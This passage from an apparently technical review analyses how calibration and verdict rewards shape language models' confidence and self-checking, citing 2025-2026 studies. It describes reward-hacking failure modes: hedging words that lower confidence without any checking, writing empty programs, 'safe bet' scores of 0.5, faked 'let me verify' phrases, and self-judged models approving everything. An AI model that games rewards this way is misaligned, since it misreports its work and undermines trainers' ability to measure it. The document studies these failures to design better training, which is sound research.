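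But the loss came mostly from overconfidence. The earlier estimate of resolution, with the same assumption about calibration gaps, gives about 0.043 on TriviaQA with the alternatives and backtracking and 0.044 without them. On NonambigQA, the figures are 0.047 and 0.046. Removing all the reasoning lowers resolution to 0.028 on TriviaQA and 0.012 on NonambigQA. So the reasoning as a whole helped the model separate right answers from wrong ones, while the alternatives and backtracking mainly kept it from being overconfident. The falls in AUROC of 0.05 and 0.02 suggest that they may also have helped a little with separating right answers from wrong ones.

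The model's confidence evidently also depends in part on how doubtful its reasoning sounds. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the reasoning to remove expressions of doubt, the model became more overconfident, yet its AUROC rose. On TriviaQA it now chose almost only 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were generally right. GPT-4.1's own knowledge of the answers may have influenced its rewriting, which could have raised AUROC artificially. Because of this dependence on wording, a calibration reward could teach a model to write "maybe" more often, which would lower its confidence without any new check.

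Yoon and colleagues also found that models without reasoning training can give better confidence estimates when shown a few examples of reasoning with alternatives and backtracking. For GLM-4, one of the three models tested, AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.03, while accuracy rose by less than two points. The other two also improved on both datasets. But making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning didn't reliably help, so length alone is not enough.

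### More effort and a second look

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, are less optimistic about longer reasoning. They tested commercial models from early 2025, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. When they raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from low to high, calibration improved where accuracy rose substantially. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose by more than accuracy did.

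Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 points and Claude's by 2. They suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought. It may, but the error would probably rise anyway because only persistent mistakes were selected. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 60% and it can't tell which answers are right, it should raise its confidence by 10 points on all of them, including those it still gets wrong.

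In another experiment, a fresh copy of the model read the first copy's reasoning and gave a new confidence in the original answer. Asking for this review in neutral terms slightly increased average calibration error. Asking the fresh copy to find flaws reduced the error for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, most clearly on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident.

Part of the improvement may be hedging. A model asked to look for flaws will probably find something to doubt in right answers as well as wrong ones, and if the model is overconfident, lowering its confidence in all of them reduces calibration error. On StrategyQA, an easier set, the most critical version of the request made average calibration slightly worse, as general doubt would. Mei and colleagues report calibration error but not AUROC, so we can't tell how much the second look helped the models find their mistakes.

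### When a self-check is informative

A model can also judge its answer in a single word, with no written reasoning. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether this verdict predicts correctness better than the token probabilities the model already produces with the answer. For each multiple-choice question, Phalod took the option with the highest average token probability as the model's answer. The same model then judged that answer true or false, and the probability of "true" served as its confidence. The table gives the AUROC of both signals.

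| Model | Questions | Average token probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.55 or 0.62 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The self-check helped several models on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, and it helped Qwen2.5-7B most. It was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will tend to confirm it when asked. TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the result depended on the wording of the request. The DeepSeek model had learned from a strong reasoning model, but its self-check was worse than its token probabilities on both benchmarks.

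The large gain on ARC-Challenge is partly due to a weak baseline, since 0.56 is barely better than chance. Choosing answers by average token probability may also have caused errors that the model would have avoided by picking an option directly, and such errors are easy to notice afterwards. On TruthfulQA, the answer's total probability, not averaged over its tokens, was often a better signal than the self-check.

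Even a verdict like this may come from a signal the model already holds. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model sees its earlier answer, replies "Y" or "N" and then gives the answer it now believes is correct. Kumaran and colleagues cite this later work as evidence that the signal stored just after the answer also helps the model detect errors. Asking for a separate verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that the model does any new work.

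### Planting errors during training

No published study appears to have deleted, inserted or swapped individual checks in a model trained with a calibration reward. In the closest test, Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model skip its whole analysis, which removes real checks along with everything else in it.

*RFEval* (2026) provides methods for a better test. It plants flawed reasoning in a response and separates models that follow that reasoning from those that correct it, openly or silently. It measures the effect on answers, but a researcher could record stated confidence in the same way. Silent corrections would be especially interesting, because confidence might then respond to an error that the text never mentions.

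Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in the solutions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and studied its activations in 13 versions saved during training with the binary reward. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. For each version, they trained a simple predictor to detect the planted errors from the activations at a later number that depended on the mistake. Its AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for one type of error and was just as flat for the other two. The model's activations therefore carried a good signal of these errors from the start, and the binary reward did not improve it. Such a predictor can't show whether the model used the signal.

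Repeating this experiment with RLCR, and asking for a confidence each time, would help show whether RLCR teaches a model to check its answers or only to report what it already holds internally. If the model learns only to report, its internal signal should stay the same while its stated confidence begins to follow it. If the model learns to check, it should also recompute the planted step more often, and deleting the recomputation should raise its stated confidence again.

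## Does paying for verification directly work better?

To encourage a model to check its answers, a trainer can also reward it directly for judging solutions. The model reads a question and a finished solution, writes an assessment and ends with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". A program checks the verdict against the known answer and gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is accurate and 0 if it isn't. The assessment can't change whether the solution is right, so the model can only increase its reward by judging more accurately.

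### When a verdict reward pays for a check

If a solution has probability p of being right, the best verdict without a check earns an average reward of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A check raises this average only if its result can change the verdict. The table uses the check from the earlier example, which passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Share of solutions that are right | Reward for the best constant verdict | Gain from the check, verdict reward | Gain from the check, Brier score |
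|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.094 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.022 |

When 90% of the solutions are right, a solution that fails the check is still right 56% of the time. The best verdict is therefore "correct" whether or not the solution passes, so checking adds nothing to the reward. When half are right, checking raises the reward about three times as much as it does under the Brier score.

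Rewarding verdicts follows the V-shaped rule from the economics of forecasting, which has its lowest point at one half. The trainer can keep the model's starting estimate at that point by choosing solutions to show it so that half are right.

Balancing removes the reward for a constant verdict, but a model can still earn reward from an impression it already has of which answers are right. Suppose its internal signals divide a balanced batch into two equal groups, one with 70% of answers right and the other with 30%. Basing verdicts on these signals raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.70. If the check's errors are unrelated to the signals, checking then adds only 0.10 instead of 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same impression reduces the gain from checking much less, from 0.094 to 0.071. The verdict reward therefore gives the strongest incentive to check to a model that has little sense of when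 it is wrong.

### Training a model only to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models with a verdict reward and no reward for solving. At each step, the model answered a batch of math questions, and a program labelled each answer right or wrong. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong responses, along with questions the model never answered correctly. The model then judged a batch of the remaining answers, half right and half wrong, drawn from many questions. For comparison, the researchers used the binary reward to train the same models to solve problems.

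| Model | Trained on | Solving accuracy | Tokens per answer | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3B | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3B | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7B | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7B | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Solving accuracy and length are averages over six math sets. Verdict accuracy is for solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

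Models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and with far fewer tokens. But the models trained to solve may be a weak baseline. On MATH-500, the 7B model got 70.9% after training on solving and 74.7% after training on judging. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.8% for the same model without either kind of training. The sampling settings were different, so the comparison is rough, but training on solving seems to have added little here.

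Chen and colleagues think the answers are shorter because the model has learned to check only when it suspects an error. Another possibility is that training on solving made answers longer, while training on judging didn't change their length. The table has no figures for the untrained models, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

In the paper's notation, the judge receives the question and the answer but not the reasoning behind it. If the notation is accurate, the most reliable way to judge is to solve the problem again and compare results. This would be a real check. It would also make the improvement in solving less surprising, since judging would be practice at solving.

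Chen and colleagues also combined the two tasks in different ways.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating worked best, with gains of 0.9 to 2.5 points over solving alone, at the price of extra computation.

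Their batches are balanced overall but not for each question, so a model can still get some reward by approving answers to easy questions and rejecting answers to hard ones. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, prevent this at one stage of their math training by having the model judge one right and one wrong answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty gives no clue to the correct verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter model's solving scores rose by an average of 4.7 points across four math sets, although its training also included imitating a stronger model's judgments.

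### Solving and judging in one response

In *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then a verification that ends in a verdict, all in a single response. One reward covers the whole response.

| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0.25 |

A model that writes nonsense and calls it incorrect earns 0.25. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 0.25 + 0.25p if the model calls it incorrect, and p if the model calls it correct. Giving up therefore never earns more than trying. But a check that leaves the answer unchanged adds little reward. At p = 0.6, calling the answer correct earns 0.60 and following the result of the check earns 0.64. This gain of 0.04 is less than half the 0.092 gain under RLCR, so a reward for verdicts doesn't always give the model a stronger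 incentive to check.

A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by saying "correct" whenever p is above one third. Pan and colleagues saw this early in training, when the models called nearly all their answers correct and verdict accuracy rose only because the models solved more problems. The models began to recognize their errors once progress in solving slowed. RLCR should produce the same order.

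They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on difficult math problems. The table shows the 7B model's results alongside the accuracy it would get by giving every answer in a set the same verdict, whichever verdict is right more often.

| Test set | Solving accuracy | Verdict accuracy | Best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 70.1% | 59.0% |
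| AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 53.1% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
| Minerva | 35.4% | 47.5% | 64.6% |
| **Average** | 44.1% | 73.7% | 68.1% |

The model clearly learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AMC. On AIME it scored 85.8%, no better than if it had rejected every answer, and on Minerva it did much worse than if it had rejected every answer. The 1.5B model scored 91.7% on AIME, but would have scored 95.4% by rejecting everything.

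For comparison, a 7B model trained only to solve problems had an average verdict accuracy of 46.6%, not far above its solving accuracy of 41.7%, so it must have approved most of its answers. About 21 points of the 27-point improvement from 46.6% to 73.7% could come from rejecting every answer on the hard sets. The model would still have to recognize hard questions, since it doesn't know its success rate on each set, but it wouldn't have to check any answers.

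Pan and colleagues compare their single-response method with that of Liu and colleagues, who trained the same three base models to judge their own solutions in a separate prompt. The single-response method took 51% to 71% as much training time, and its accuracy was 2.7 to 5.3 points higher on verdicts and 0.4 to 2.2 points higher on solving problems.

Most of this advantage in accuracy seems to come from another change. Training usually penalizes a model for drifting from a fixed copy of itself, and Pan and colleagues replaced this copy with the current model every four passes through the data. Without the replacements, the 3B model's verdict accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 74.3% with the separate prompt, and the 7B model solved 42.6% of problems, compared with 42.9%. Combining the tasks saves time, but there is little evidence that it makes either more accurate.

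### Where the two routes meet

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a judge called the Explanatory Verifier, based on Qwen3-8B. It reads a question and two candidate solutions, writes out its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The math data contained 3,634 such pairs from 628 questions. The reward is a logarithmic score, which is a calibration reward, but here it trains the model to judge solutions it is given.

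The Explanatory Verifier's reward converts each rating v into a probability that the solution is right, 0.1 + 0.08v, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A rating of 10 earns −0.11 if the solution is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, and a rating of 5 earns −0.69 either way. The verifier can't change the solutions, so it can't raise its reward by giving up on a problem, and the reward needs no bonus for correctness.

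The best rating v makes 0.1 + 0.08v equal to the solution's true chance of being right. A solution with an 80% chance should therefore get 8.75, and any solution with a chance of 90% or more should get 10. In a balanced batch, the check from the worked example raises the average score per rating by 0.205. After rescaling so that the best and worst scores are 1 apart, the gain is 0.093, nearly the same as the Brier score's 0.094.

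Garg and colleagues avoided squared error because they think it often pushes predictions to the extremes. They don't test this, and theory doesn't support it, since squared error is a proper scoring rule. A more likely cause is the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found in GRPO, which comes from dividing by the standard deviation. That bias would apply here because the model judges the same two solutions 16 times, and switching to a logarithmic score would not remove it.

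In the second stage of training, which added programming problems, the ratings instead gathered around 5. The reward favors this rating when a judge can't tell whether a solution is right and about half of the solutions are. Many responses were also reaching the length limit. Garg and colleagues doubled the limit, removed the hardest problems, enlarged the batches and added a small reward for varied output. Because they made these changes together, it isn't clear which ones mattered, but the results suggest that a judge gives middling ratings when it can't finish a check within the length limit.

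Before training, Qwen3-8B rated most solutions 10, and about half were right whatever the rating. After training, the ratings were more spread out, and the share of right solutions rose with the rating, close to the line for perfect calibration. The verifier also learned to recognize when both solutions were wrong, which is useful because a majority vote can't detect repeated errors. On problems it never solved in 16 attempts, Qwen3-8B often repeated the same wrong solution.

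The ratings can also save computation. In one test, a model generated more solutions only if the verifier rated its first two as wrong. With Qwen3-32B, this method reached 77% on AIME 2025 using three quarters as many tokens as majority voting. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B received the verifier's comments before giving a final answer. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 71% on AIME 2025 and from 77% to 80% on AIME 2024, but each set has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to about two problems and one problem, respectively.

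Training the verifier to judge answers barely changed how well it solved problems itself. It scored 78% on AIME 2024 and 68% on AIME 2025, compared with 77% and 66% for the original Qwen3-8B.

### A good verdict without a written check

High verdict accuracy doesn't show that a model has checked its answers. In *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model gives its verdict without writing an assessment. When it finishes a solution, the researchers read the probability it assigns to one otherwise unused token. A squared-error penalty pushes a score based on this probability towards 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones. The model is trained on solving problems in the usual way at the same time.

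The verification score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Qwen2.5-7B, trained to verify as well as solve, averaged 79.6% on five math sets, compared with 49.2% for a model trained only to solve and then asked to verify its solutions. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 80.0% on the same solutions. With another model and a broader range of subjects, the score stayed between 65% and 70% during training.

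The model may have checked its work while solving, but it did no new work between finishing the solution and giving the verdict. A small model can therefore do quite well on a verdict reward in math by reporting an impression it already has. A researcher would have to train the same model with and without a written assessment to find out how much the assessment adds in FABSVer or the Explanatory Verifier.

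Joint training can also bring back the problem of models giving up. *V_1* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs. If the training pairs can include two wrong programs, the model may start to write empty ones, because they are easy to judge. *V_1* prevents this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

The paper also describes a "safe bet" collapse, in which the model scores every program 0.5, and prevents it by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the outcome. The model then has to commit to a high or low score, so it no longer has a reason to report 60% when that is its actual estimate.

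### Do trained judges check without being asked?

When solving and judging are separate tasks, the verdict reward does not apply to the tokens of a solution. As with masked calibration rewards, it can affect solving only through the parameters the two tasks share.

Liu and colleagues looked for such an effect by counting solutions that contained words such as "verify" or "recheck". They report that the share of these solutions rose, compared with training on solving alone, by 0.05 for the 1.5B model, 1.09 for the 3B model and 1.05 for the 7B model. These must be percentage points, since a share can't rise by more than 1, so the two larger models produced about one more such solution in a hundred. Among solutions with these words, accuracy was 1.7 to 6.5 percentage points higher than for the models trained only to solve. That may reflect better checks, but the two groups of solutions may also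 answer different questions.

One of the paper's examples shows why counting words is not enough. The task is to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model trained only to solve answered 222 and "verified" that it was divisible by 2 and 3, but overlooked that a multiple of 30 must end in 0. The model trained on both tasks answered 2220 and checked both the last digit and the digit sum.

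Chen and colleagues used a better test. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the beginnings to include mistakes, and asked models to continue from there. The models did not have to give a verdict on the reasoning. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained model, while the model trained to solve did only slightly better than the untrained one. This is the strongest evidence that training on judging carries over to unprompted checking. However, a model could also recover by ignoring the flawed beginning and starting again, so it would help to know how often the models identify the planted mistake.

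Results from programming provide some indirect support. *V_1* compared models trained with eight responses per problem, either all for solving or half for solving and half for judging. The models that also judged were 2.7 to 8.7 points more accurate on three sets of programming problems, despite training on half as many solving attempts. *V_1* suggests that these models may have become better at checking their work as they reason, but doesn't measure this.

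Training small models to judge answers seems to make them somewhat better at correcting themselves, though the Explanatory Verifier hardly improved at solving problems. None of these experiments includes a model trained with RLCR, so they can't show whether rewarding verification directly produces more checking than rewarding calibration. The models have at most 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues note that the effect may not hold for larger ones.

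### Why not reward the checks themselves?

A trainer could also give a bonus for each check that appears in the text. If the bonus is 0.05, writing "let me verify" ten times adds 0.50 to the reward, whether or not the model calculates anything. Reasoning models already recheck more than they need to, and this bonus would encourage them to write even more.

A verdict reward gives nothing for empty checks, because they don't make the verdict more accurate. It also gives less for each additional real check. In a balanced batch, the first check from the worked example raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.80. A second check with unrelated errors raises it to 0.86, and a third to 0.88. A second check that only repeats the first calculation and its errors adds nothing. With a length penalty of 0.10 per check, only the first check adds more reward than the penalty takes away.

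This protection depends on labels from outside the model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines what happens when a model's own verdicts are used to reward its answers. The model can then get more reward by approving everything, and it soon approves almost every response. Over 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell by about 19 points, to well below where it had started.
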